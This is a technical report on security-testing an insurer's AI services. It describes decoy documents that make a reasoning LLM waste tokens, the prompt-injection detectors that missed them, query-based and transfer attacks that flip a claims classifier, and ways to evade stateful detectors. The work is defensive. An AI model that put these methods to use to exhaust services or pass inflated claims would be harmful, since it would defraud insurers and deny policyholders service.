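A cap on reasoning tokens harms people with difficult questions. Someone who asks how three policies apply to a long hospital stay may need 6,000 tokens of reasoning, while a vandal can choose questions that stay just under the cap. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and 2% of them need more than 4,000 tokens, a 4,000-token cap cuts off 200 answers a day. The insurer can use its logs to estimate the percentage of questions affected before choosing a cap.

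With a reasoning model, the cap may leave a customer without an answer. Kumar and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning can use up the whole output allowance, so the application pays for an empty response. If this happened to a patient who uploaded a letter containing a decoy, the cap would protect the insurer's other customers, but the clinic would still have denied that patient the service.

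It might be better to cap most answers at 4,000 tokens and set aside ten slots for longer ones. The assistant would move a question to the queue for those slots if its answer reached the cap. An attacker could fill the ten slots and make people with hard questions wait, but everyone else would still have the other 90.

Time limits would also cut off more answers to legitimate users during an attack, because the service generates tokens more slowly when it is busy. A 60-second limit allows 3,000 tokens at the usual speed, but only 1,500 at half speed. Time limits are useful for stopping stuck requests, but a token cap is a fairer way to limit the computation each request uses.

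Capping the reasoning effort only partly limits the attack. Kumar and colleagues tested o1 at low, medium and high effort. The decoy raised reasoning from 345 to 4,940 tokens at low effort and from 806 to 10,176 at high effort. Under attack, the model used about half as many reasoning tokens at low effort as at high, but the amplification factor was no lower. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the effort from the user's question alone, so that an untrusted document can't raise it.

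### Budgets per account

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends quotas, usage monitoring and manual approval of expensive actions. The important decision for the insurer is what the quota counts, because ten requests a minute from one account could use 5,000 tokens or 230,000.

A token budget is better, but an attacker can use it all at once. If the insurer allows each account 20,000 tokens an hour, the vandal's 20 accounts have 400,000 tokens between them, only about 2% of the 18 million the service can produce in that time. But if each account starts five 4,000-token answers at the same moment, the answers fill all 100 slots for 80 seconds. The vandal can repeat this every hour.

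Limiting how many answers each account can have in progress prevents this. With a limit of one, 20 accounts can hold at most 20 slots, however long the answers are. Most policyholders ask one question at a time, so they wouldn't notice the limit. A clinic where five people share an account would, but the insurer could give it a higher limit after verifying the clinic's identity.

The insurer can make extra accounts harder to open by requiring a policy number for each one, which most public chatbots can't do. It should also test whether one person can use family members' policies, old policies or stolen passwords to get more accounts than assumed in the scope.

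### Fair scheduling

A fair scheduler limits each account's share only when people are waiting. It gives each free slot to the waiting account that has used the fewest tokens recently, so policyholders with short questions go ahead of accounts that have just received several long answers. At quiet times, anyone can use the spare capacity, so a fair scheduler interferes less with legitimate hard questions than a low cap does.

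The insurer has to do this in its own software because its provider sees all policyholders as one customer and can't share the slots fairly among them.

Fair queuing alone doesn't interrupt answers that have already started. If the vandal fills all the slots during a quiet moment, the next policyholder may wait up to 80 seconds. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that gives each request about 1,024 tokens before switching to another. At 50 tokens a second, this would shorten the longest wait for a free slot to about 20 seconds.

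Switching also uses resources, because the server must either keep a paused answer's keys and values in memory or recompute them later. The attack by Wang and colleagues made a server waste time on this work. Li and colleagues also found that time slices delay legitimate long answers and can reduce their quality. The tester should repeat the load test with the scheduler on and enough traffic to fill the memory.

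### Recognising costly requests

A filter that looks for malicious text will probably miss many of these attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried three prompt-injection detectors, and none flagged their decoys. Liu and colleagues checked the questions and the first 2,000 tokens of the answers, but caught only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb questions. These questions are hard to detect because they are real puzzles that an honest user might also ask.

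Repetition is easier to recognise, so the insurer could stop any answer that repeats the same phrase 50 times. This should catch many LoopLLM-style loops with little effect on honest users. Li and colleagues found that such checks gave limited protection against ThinkTrap, whose outputs often avoid obvious repetition. A stricter detector may also cut off a long table or a list of similar claims.

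Rewriting an uploaded document before the reasoning model reads it can disrupt a decoy. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, rewriting cut the reasoning caused by a general-purpose decoy from 3,710 to 250 tokens. With a decoy written to fit its document, reasoning was still 1.5 times the normal level. Accuracy was 40–50% after rewriting, compared with 60% on clean documents that had not been rewritten. The insurer would therefore have to check that the rewritten letters still contain the right drugs and dates.

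### Pricing

Charging by the token makes direct attacks more expensive for the attacker. ReasoningBomb partly targets flat-rate subscriptions, where users pay the same however much an answer costs the provider. The insurer's chat page is free, so the vandal pays nothing per question.

If the provider charges the insurer €10 per million output tokens, the 100,000 questions in the scope would cost €500 with answers of ordinary length, €4,000 if every answer reached the 4,000-token cap, and €23,000 if every answer were 46 times the ordinary length. The cap therefore reduces the possible loss by more than four-fifths.

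Charging sick people for asking about their cover would make little sense, but the insurer could charge brokers if it opens the API to them. At the same price, the vandal's €2,000 would buy 200 million tokens, enough to keep all 100 slots busy for 11 hours. Pricing would deter a casual vandal, but not one willing to spend that much. It would also make an innocent broker pay for tokens wasted on a decoy in a clinic's letter.

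The insurer could set a monthly spending limit with its provider, but an attacker can then cause an outage by using up the budget. If the assistant stops at €5,000 and an attacker reaches that limit on the third of the month, no policyholder can use it until the next month. An alert at €2,000 and lower limits for the accounts responsible would protect the budget without shutting down the service.

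## Testing whether queries can be used to change a classifier's decisions

Some attackers would rather get a particular decision from a service than slow it down. The clinic in the insurer's scope wants the claims classifier to switch its label for inflated bills from "refer" to "pay", and it can keep changing a claim on the pre-check page before it submits anything.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied the same problem for spam filters in 2005. Their filters were linear classifiers, which score a message by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 3, and an advert scores 3.5 because "prize" has a weight of 2.1 and "click" has 1.4. Adding "meeting" at −0.4 and "regards" at −0.3 lowers the score to 2.8, so the advert gets through with its original text unchanged. A spammer who doesn't know the weights can take a message that the filter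 only just blocks, add one word at a time, and note which words get it through.

NIST's (2025) taxonomy lists this work among the early demonstrations of adversarial examples. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to produce them for neural networks too, but it required full access to the model. Later researchers found ways to produce them using only queries.

### The permitted change and the query budget

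A test needs a limit on how much the attacker may alter the input, because anyone can get the label "dog" by sending a picture of a dog. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

*F*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with the size of δ at most ε,

where *F* gives the model's label and ε is the limit.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values by 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L0 measure is the number of values that changed, which is 2. The L2 measure is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L∞ measure is the largest single change, 0.04. Many image experiments limit L∞ to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

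An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs it to return one particular label. The targeted attack is much harder on a model with 1,000 classes. The insurer's classifier returns only "pay" or "refer", so the two attacks are the same.

The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make for one input, including those that find a starting point. The success rate within that budget should cover only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, since approving an inflated claim that no one has manipulated is an ordinary error. The insurer's scope meets this condition by starting with 500 inflated claims that the classifier labels "refer". It allows 1,000 queries for each claim, and NIST says that recent methods typically need fewer.

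### Searching with scores

An attacker with full access can calculate the slope of the score, which shows how raising or lowering each input value would change it. An attacker who sees only the score has to estimate the slope. One method, natural evolution strategies (NES), works like this:

1. Draw a random direction, meaning a set of small increases and decreases to all the input values at once.
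2. Query the model with the input moved slightly in that direction, then with the input moved equally far in the opposite direction.
3. Divide the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs, and multiply the direction by the result.
4. Do the same for more random directions and average the results.
5. Move the input a short way in the direction that should lower the score for the correct label, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and start again.

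If an input has two values, and the score falls by 2 for each unit added to the first and rises by 1 for each unit added to the second, the true slope is (−2, 1). Moving both values up lowers the score by 1 per unit, which gives an estimate of (−1, −1). Moving the first up and the second down lowers it by 3 per unit, which gives an estimate of (−3, 3). After four queries, the average of the two estimates is (−2, 1), which matches the true slope.

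With two values, the attacker could also have tested each one separately in four queries. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so testing each in both directions would take 301,056 queries for a single step, compared with 100 for fifty random directions.

Saving queries this way makes the estimate very rough. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions give an estimate with a cosine similarity to the true slope of about √(50/150,528), or 0.02. A budget of 1,000 queries allows ten such steps. Attackers get a better estimate by changing neighbouring pixels together, because the slope tends to be similar across a small patch of an image.

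The Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a slope. The attacker puts a coloured square at a random place on the image, keeps it if the score for the correct label falls, and removes it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Random search also suits inputs with no meaningful slope, such as a field that holds one of 40 department codes.

The insurer's page rounds scores to two decimals, so two slightly different claims may both score 0.93. The clinic would then have to make larger changes to a claim to see any difference in its score.

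### Searching with labels alone

If the interface returns only labels, a small change to an input is informative only at the decision boundary, where the label changes. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an input that already gets the wanted label and move it closer to the original input.

In the Boundary Attack, the earliest method of this kind, the attacker takes a random step sideways and a small step towards the original. If the label is still the wanted one, the attacker keeps the new position, and otherwise goes back and tries another. Many of these steps fail, so the attack uses a lot of queries. HopSkipJump uses the labels more carefully:

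1. Find the boundary between the starting input and the original by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change of label.
2. From the boundary, send many copies with small random changes and note which ones get the wanted label.
3. Average those changes, counting a change as positive if it got the wanted label and as negative if it didn't. The average points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the region with the wanted label.
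4. Take a step in that direction, then search back towards the original for a new boundary point that is closer to it.
5. Repeat until the input is within the permitted change or the budget runs out.

The halving search in step 1 takes few queries. If the boundary lies somewhere along a line 10 units long, checking every 0.01 units could take 1,000 queries. Repeatedly halving the line finds the boundary to within 0.01 in 10 queries, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Step 2 uses most of the queries. With 100 random changes, each round takes about 110 queries, so 1,000 queries are enough for nine rounds.

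The clinic could profit from the halving search alone. Suppose its bill of €1,900 gets "refer", the same claim at €400 gets "pay", and raising the amount never changes "refer" back to "pay". The clinic can find the highest amount that still gets "pay", to the nearest euro, in 11 queries. If that amount is €1,240 and a fair price would be €900, the clinic can overcharge by €340 without an examiner seeing the bill.

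The insurer's pass mark would miss this, because it counts only claims whose amount stays the same. The tester should also report how far above a fair price the amount can go before the classifier refers the claim.

### How much the choice of attack matters

Newer label-only attacks on images simplify the search. RayS changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to decide which values to raise and which to lower. It reverses the changes in half of the image, then in quarters and smaller parts, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. A later attack, ADBA, uses fewer queries by comparing two candidates directly instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary.

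*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the starting point with DPAttack, which builds its first pattern of changes from the coarse and fine detail in the image without using any queries. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the boundary was 0.078 away on average in this direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction, so the search begins close to the limit of 0.05. DPAttack then reverses patches that follow the pattern, whereas RayS and ADBA reverse fixed blocks that cut across it.

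The table gives success rates on ResNet-50 for untargeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded against the model in about one in five attempts, while DPAttack succeeded in 39 out of 40. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester has tried several attacks, including recent ones.

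Each figure comes from 200 images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. HopSkipJump's rate fell from 20.0% to 16.5% when the budget rose from 300 to 400 queries, although a larger budget can't make an attack worse.

The median number of queries per success can also be misleading because it leaves out failures. With a budget of 1,000 queries, a version of an attack called Bounce had a median of 8, while DPAttack had a median of 36. But Bounce solved some easy cases quickly and succeeded on only 22% of the images overall. A tester should report the success rate at several budgets, as in the table, instead of a median alone.

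Results also vary between models. Liu and colleagues needed 3,000 queries to reach 88.5% against a larger image model on a different set of photographs. The insurer can't assume that a query count from a published test applies to its own classifier.

### Label-only attacks on four commercial services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, using randomly chosen photographs from the public ImageNet collection and the same L∞ limit of 0.05. They compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest earlier method in their experiments, because the services charge for queries.

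| Service | ADBA: success rate | ADBA: average queries | DPAttack: success rate | DPAttack: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

With the limit doubled to 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on 97–100% of the images with an average of 16 queries, and ADBA on 56–99%.

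The averages cover only successful attacks. On three of the services, ADBA also needed fewer than 30 queries when it succeeded, so DPAttack's main improvement there was a higher success rate. DPAttack saved a large number of queries only on Imagga.

An attack counted as successful if the service no longer gave the correct label, so the results don't show that an attacker could choose the new label, which would be harder. These attacks show that hiding scores gives an image service little protection. An ordinary daily limit would also be far too high to stop an attack that uses twenty queries.

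The researchers paid for their queries and kept the volume low, but they acknowledge that such tests may technically break a service's terms of use. The insurer owns its classifier, so it can avoid this problem by testing an isolated copy.

### Transfer attacks and substitute models

An adversarial example for one model often works on another model trained for the same task. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. The attacker has full access to the substitute, so they can compute its gradients without querying the target.

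The substitute can be a public model or one the attacker trains. NIST describes work by Papernot and colleagues, who sent inputs to the target and trained a substitute on the answers. Other researchers trained several substitutes without querying the target and looked for examples that fooled every substitute. Such examples transfer to the target because different models tend to learn similar decision boundaries. How well they transfer depends on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity.

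A chain of clinics that trains a substitute model on its own past claims could also add invented claims to the training data, using the pre-check page to label them. The clinics could then do most of their searching for claims that change the decision offline, so the insurer would see few of the attempts. The insurer's scope leaves out model copying as a harm in itself, but the tester still has to allow a rough copy as a step in this attack.

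*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) compared transfer attacks with query-based attacks in a simulated online shop. An AI assistant in the shop stores customers' photographs and consults them when it recommends products. The attacker alters a photograph so that the assistant will later retrieve it and recommend the attacker's product. The transfer attack, which used public image models as substitutes and made no queries, succeeded 71.3% of the time and took two minutes. NES with 1,000 score queries succeeded 58.3% of the time and took about 45 minutes. No query-based version succeeded more than 64.7% of the time, even with up to 10,000 queries.

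*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) describes transfer attacks as generally less effective than attacks that query the target. This is compatible with Qian's result if Qian's substitutes were unusually good. In Qian's other tests, the average success rate was 81.2% when the attacker and the shop used the same public image model and 68.8% when they used different ones. Liu and colleagues similarly say that substitutes become much less useful if their design or data differ too much from the target's. Qian's result also comes from one author's simulation, so it is weak evidence that transfer attacks are better in general.

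Public image models resemble one another more closely than any public model resembles the insurer's classifier, so the insurer's tester should train a substitute on 5,000 claims, as the scope allows, and measure how often its examples transfer. Even a low rate may be enough for a clinic to get an altered claim paid. If each altered version of a claim has a 20% chance of working on the real classifier, and the chances are independent, ten versions give an 89% chance that at least one works. But versions from the same substitute often fail for the same reason, so the tester should count how many claims change to "pay" within ten tries instead of relying on this calculation.

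### Whether people notice the changes

Image researchers limit the size of a change largely so that people won't notice it. Panebianco and colleagues tested whether the limit achieves this. They altered photographs of cats so that a classifier would label them "dog", and asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked, from 0 (unaltered) to 3 (very visibly altered). All the attacks had the same L∞ limit of 0.05.

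Besides the Square Attack, the study included two versions of SimBA. The plain version changes one pixel value at a time by a fixed step, while SimBA-DCT adds faint wave patterns across the image. The researchers' own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its changes so they spread smoothly over neighbouring pixels. In a separate experiment with a limit of 0.1, the researchers saved the altered images as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, and measured how many lost less than 0.05 of the classifier's confidence in "dog".

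| Attack | Ratings of unaltered or slightly altered | Images that lost almost no confidence as JPEGs |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.3% | 1.3% |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% | 18.7% |
| SimBA | 27.2% | 2.0% |
| Square Attack | 8.9% | 15.3% |

The same numerical limit allows both changes that most people overlook and ones that almost everyone sees. The least visible attack was also the most fragile. A tester who gives altered images directly to a model may report successes that would disappear once the service's software compressed the upload.

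Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE succeeded on 89% of images after compression, but this figure is the share of images for which the classifier's confidence fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops searching as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so an image counted as a success could end up with a confidence of about 0.2. The 18.7% in the table is a safer figure. ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries, far more than the insurer's scope allows.

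The survey asked people to look for alterations, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. People who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of picture, including the unaltered ones. Most respondents were probably under 30, which the researchers inferred from where they had advertised the survey.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible, and the clinic may have no reason to. If the classifier returns "pay", no examiner reads the claim, so odd wording would be noticed only if the insurer later audits paid claims.

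### What attackers do in practice

Researchers have beaten commercial security products with these methods. The best-documented query-based case is an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2019-20634. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, where ordinary users would never have looked. Researchers collected these scores, trained a substitute model on them, and used what they learned to write emails that the real filter scored more favourably.

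Another case involved Cylance, whose product used machine learning to detect malicious software. In 2019, researchers found a universal bypass, a single addition that worked on many different malicious files. They had studied the product itself as well as its verdicts, so the case doesn't show what an attacker could do with query access alone. But it illustrates how little effort an attack takes once somebody has found an alteration that works on many inputs. If one phrase in the notes field turned a large share of the insurer's referrals into payments, a clinic would need no further queries and could pass the phrase on to others. The tester should therefore try every successful change on the other inflated claims.

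According to NIST, neither case led to attacks by criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) similarly objects that in many supposedly real-world cases, academics attacked real products without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. That objection is weaker for the insurer, since a clinic that inflates its bills has an obvious motive.

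Apruzzese and colleagues, from universities and industry, looked for real attackers who used the methods in research papers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who computed gradients, the slopes described above, to craft an attack.

Apruzzese and colleagues' main case was a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector sent images it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring the images.

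This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but not that better ones are rare. The sample contains only the 4,600 images for which the detector's result was uncertain, so it leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method they used. If an attacker had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have classified the page as harmless and no analyst would have seen the image.

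Simple methods can also do a lot of damage. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, ID.me, an identity-checking service for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get the service to accept fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

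*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it, and because the input values depend on one another. This argument only partly applies to the insurer, because it built its pre-check page for people to query. Outsiders still can't see its model's gradients, and the fields of a claim do depend on one another.

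An attacker can also search effectively without knowing what a gradient is. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients would try random changes and keep the best one. A billing clerk who keeps rewording a claim until the page returns "pay" does the same by hand. The insurer should include this attack in its test, perhaps by giving a few experienced claims staff an afternoon with the pre-check page and 20 inflated bills.

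### Why a changed claim must remain a valid claim

Most random changes to a claim make it invalid, whereas almost any set of pixel values is still an image. An algorithm designed for images might change treatment code 4120 to 4120.3, or raise one line of a bill without changing the total. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of malicious Windows software, makes the general point that an attack on a model's input features is useful only if the attacker can make the same changes to the real object. NIST reports that methods from image research produced impossible examples when researchers applied them to network traffic and phishing detection.

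The tester should decide in advance which changes count. For an inflated bill of €1,900, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Does the form accept it? | How to count it if the label becomes "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment code that doesn't exist | No | Failure |
| Lines of the bill that no longer add up to the total | No | Failure |
| Amount reduced to €1,240 | Yes | Separately, as overcharging below the referral threshold |
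| A false diagnosis that would justify the bill | Yes | Separately, as a false statement |
| The same facts in different words | Yes | Success |
| Another accurate department code | Yes | Success |

The false diagnosis needs its own category because the classifier's decision may have been correct for the information it received. If the patient really had that illness, the insurer should pay. Making the model less sensitive to small changes wouldn't solve this, but checking a sample of claims against medical records might.

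These rules can greatly reduce the measured success rate. Suppose an unrestricted attack turns 210 of the 500 inflated claims into "pay" (42%). The form rejects 150 of these, and another 48 have a different treatment or amount. That leaves 12 successes (2.4%), which is still above the pass mark of 5 claims.

Discarding invalid claims after the attack also understates the risk, because the unrestricted search used most of its queries on changes that could never work. A second search that allows only valid changes at every step might find 31 successes instead of 12. NIST describes a similar method for network data, which learns the rules that valid inputs follow and moves each altered input back to the nearest valid input.

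Strict rules can make the attacker's search easier by leaving fewer options to try. Suppose a claim allows six accurate wordings of the treatment note, three accurate department codes, two orders for the lines of the bill and five possible submission days. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 180 versions. The clinic can try them all within its budget of 1,000 queries, without scores or a clever algorithm. The tester can do the same for all 500 claims with 90,000 queries to an isolated copy.

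A model can also fail this test even if single changes rarely alter its decisions. If each version of a claim independently had a 1% chance of getting "pay", a tester who tried one version per claim would find about 5 successes in 500 and approve the classifier. A clinic that tried all 180 versions of each claim would succeed with 84% of its claims. Real versions of the same claim are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the tester can only find it by trying as many versions per claim as the clinic would.

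A claim may face more checks after the model labels it "pay". *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* notes that real attackers have to get past a whole system, while researchers usually attack a model on its own. The insurer may check for duplicate bills, compare each price with the clinic's usual charges and audit some claims after payment. The tester should send every successful claim through a test copy of these checks and report both how many claims changed to "pay" and how many the insurer would have paid.

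## Detecting or disrupting attack queries against classifiers

An attacker searching for a version of a claim that the classifier will label "pay" has to send many similar claims and rely on accurate answers. Without changing its classifier, the insurer can look for series of similar queries, which researchers call stateful detection, or alter the scores it returns to mislead the attacker.

Making the model more robust would protect it however the attacker found the altered input. In adversarial training, the developer adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and often works poorly against attacks not used in training. In randomised smoothing, the service adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and returns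 the most common label. This gives a mathematical guarantee that small enough changes to the input can't alter the answer. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and at least 90% of all possible noisy copies get the winning label, no change with an L2 size below 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 can alter it. Detection and altered scores offer no such guarantee, and they do nothing against an attacker who already has a working example. But smoothing may need hundreds of model runs per answer, and adding noise to a category such as a department code makes little sense.

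### How a detector recognises similar queries

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses* (2023) describes the usual parts of a detector: a program that summarizes each query, a store of past summaries, and a similarity threshold. If a new query's summary is too similar to a stored one, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first detector of this kind. They trained a neural network to turn images into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector measures how far a new query is from its *k* nearest earlier queries, and a short distance suggests an attack. Because it compares each query with several earlier ones, an honest user can send the same photograph twice without triggering an alarm.

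To limit the computation spent on comparisons, the detector cleared its history after each alarm. As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains, the detector can therefore raise at most one alarm for every *k* + 1 queries. With *k* = 50, an attack of 1,000 queries would cause at most 19 alarms. If the detector also keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker with five accounts can send 250 queries without causing an alarm, which is more than the 180 the clinic needed to try every valid version of its claim.

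*Blacklight* (2020), which Li, Shan and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2022, replaced the neural network with fingerprints that take much less computation to compare:

1. Round each pixel value down to a coarse level, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Divide the image into short runs of pixels and compute a hash of each run, a code that changes completely if any level in the run changes.
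3. Store a random selection of these hashes in one database for all accounts.
4. Flag a new query if it shares enough hashes with an earlier one.

If each level spans 50 pixel values, the values 52, 61, 148 and 203 become levels 1, 1, 2 and 4. If an attacker changes them to 55, 58, 146 and 201, the levels and the hash stay the same. Changing 203 to 198 would lower the last level to 3 and produce an unrelated hash, but many other runs of pixels in the image would still match.

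*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses* reports that Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%, though this best result doesn't show what a typical attacker would achieve. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that honest queries can also look alike, and that attackers can adjust their queries to stay below the similarity threshold.

### Using scores to tell attacks from honest look-alikes

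A security camera that sends a classifier one picture after another produces very similar queries without attacking it. To distinguish such queries from attacks, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) adds a second step. After using fingerprints to collect similar queries, the detector checks how the model's scores (its "soft labels") change over time.

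An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the scores tend to drift, for example from 0.93 to 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84. Scores for a series of similar but unrelated queries should go up and down without a pattern. The second step applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether earlier values in a series help predict later ones. It needs at least 15 similar queries.

Lee and colleagues tested 100 series of each kind below, with 50 photographs per series, and tuned one version of Blacklight for overall accuracy. The table gives the number of series flagged on ImageNet.

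| Series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-step detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |

A separate test mixed attack queries into a stream of honest ones. The two-step detector flagged almost all of the attack queries and 6% of the honest ones. Default Blacklight flagged 91% of the attack queries and 42% of the honest ones, while the tuned version flagged 54% of the attack queries and almost no honest ones. Camera pictures made up 2,000 of the 7,000 honest queries and caused most of default Blacklight's false alarms, so its false alarm rate would be much lower on a service that receives few such pictures.

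The two-step detector might still flag honest clinics, because a clinic that adds a missing diagnosis, corrects a date and then attaches a referral would also see its score move steadily in one direction. The honest series in these tests came from cameras, random photographs and noise, so the tests don't measure how often the detector flags people who correct their own claims.

Detection can also come too late to stop an attack. The detector took up to 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, while DPAttack needed about 20 to succeed against the commercial image services. The clinic's search for the highest amount that gets "pay" takes 11 queries, which is too few for the second step to begin.

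Storage is a smaller problem. The detector used at most 7.5 megabytes for fingerprints and 17.9 megabytes for scores, but it kept only a limited history. It sampled 75 runs of pixels from each ImageNet photograph, so a million queries a day would produce 75 million entries. Lee and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact storage structure that needs about 6.2 bits per entry at their error setting, or 58 megabytes a day in theory. Their ordinary server processed 30,000 queries in about two and a half minutes, or 5 milliseconds each.

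### Attackers who know about the detector

Chen and colleagues also described query blinding, an attack on their own defence. The attacker disguises each query so that it looks unlike earlier ones but still produces a useful answer.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues present a method for evading detectors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). According to Lee and colleagues, the method first probes the detector to learn how different two queries must be to avoid an alarm, then adapts an existing attack, such as HopSkipJump, to keep its queries at least that far apart.

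Lee and colleagues tried this method on 20 images from each of two collections, with up to 50,000 queries per image. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the adapted HopSkipJump succeeded on 35% of the images and the adapted Boundary Attack on 55%. When HopSkipJump succeeded, it needed about 23,000 queries, roughly as many as it needs without a defence.

No attack got past the fingerprint step of the two-step detector, but with only 20 images tested, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Lee and colleagues ran this test only against the fingerprint step, so it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker ordered queries to hide the trend in the scores. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack are also slow, and a test with DPAttack would be more informative about current attacks.

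Attackers can exploit the fingerprints themselves. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one pixel in each run of pixels just enough to change the run's hash, while leaving the picture looking almost the same. Their own detector uses secret random rounding to make such changes harder to plan. The insurer's tester should check whether small changes to a few fields can alter all of a claim's fingerprints.

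A database shared by all accounts stops an attacker from escaping detection by opening more accounts, but it also creates more chance matches. Suppose two unrelated honest claims have a one-in-a-million chance of looking alike. If the database holds a million claims, a new honest claim has a 63% chance of matching at least one. The chance per pair would have to be about one in a billion to reduce this to 0.1%. Thousands of claims for routine dental check-ups differ only in name and date, so general similarity would be a poor test for the insurer.

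A claim must remain valid, so the insurer can do better by grouping pre-checks by policy number, clinic and treatment date, whichever account sends them. This works only if the page rejects policy numbers that don't exist. Otherwise, the clinic could invent a new patient for every version and enter the real one only when it submits the claim.

### How many false alarms staff can handle

A low false alarm rate can still create a lot of work. If a service gets a million legitimate queries a day, a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. If the detector also catches ten real attacks that day, with one alarm for each, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real.

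Published false alarm rates are often too imprecise for this calculation. A rate of 0.00, rounded to two decimals, could be anything below 0.5%, which would mean up to 5,000 false alarms a day. The 6% rate in the ImageNet test would mean 60,000.

The insurer's pre-check page might get 5,000 honest queries a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only about five false alarms a day. But if the insurer banned an account after one alarm, an honest clinic that makes 100 pre-checks a day would have an 86% chance of losing its account within 20 working days, assuming that false alarms are independent.

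It would be better to let the pre-check continue and send the claim to an examiner if the clinic later submits it. An honest clinic would wait a little longer for payment, while an attacker would lose the benefit of finding a version that gets "pay". An immediate rejection would also show the attacker which queries the detector recognises, information that Feng and colleagues' method depends on.

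### How altered scores mislead a search

The other family of defences changes the scores without changing the label. Most classifiers compute a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then convert the logits into confidences that add up to 1. Score-based attacks usually try to reduce the margin, which is the gap between the top class and the runner-up. If the displayed margin stops following the true one, the attacker keeps changes to the input that hurt the attack and discards ones that help it.

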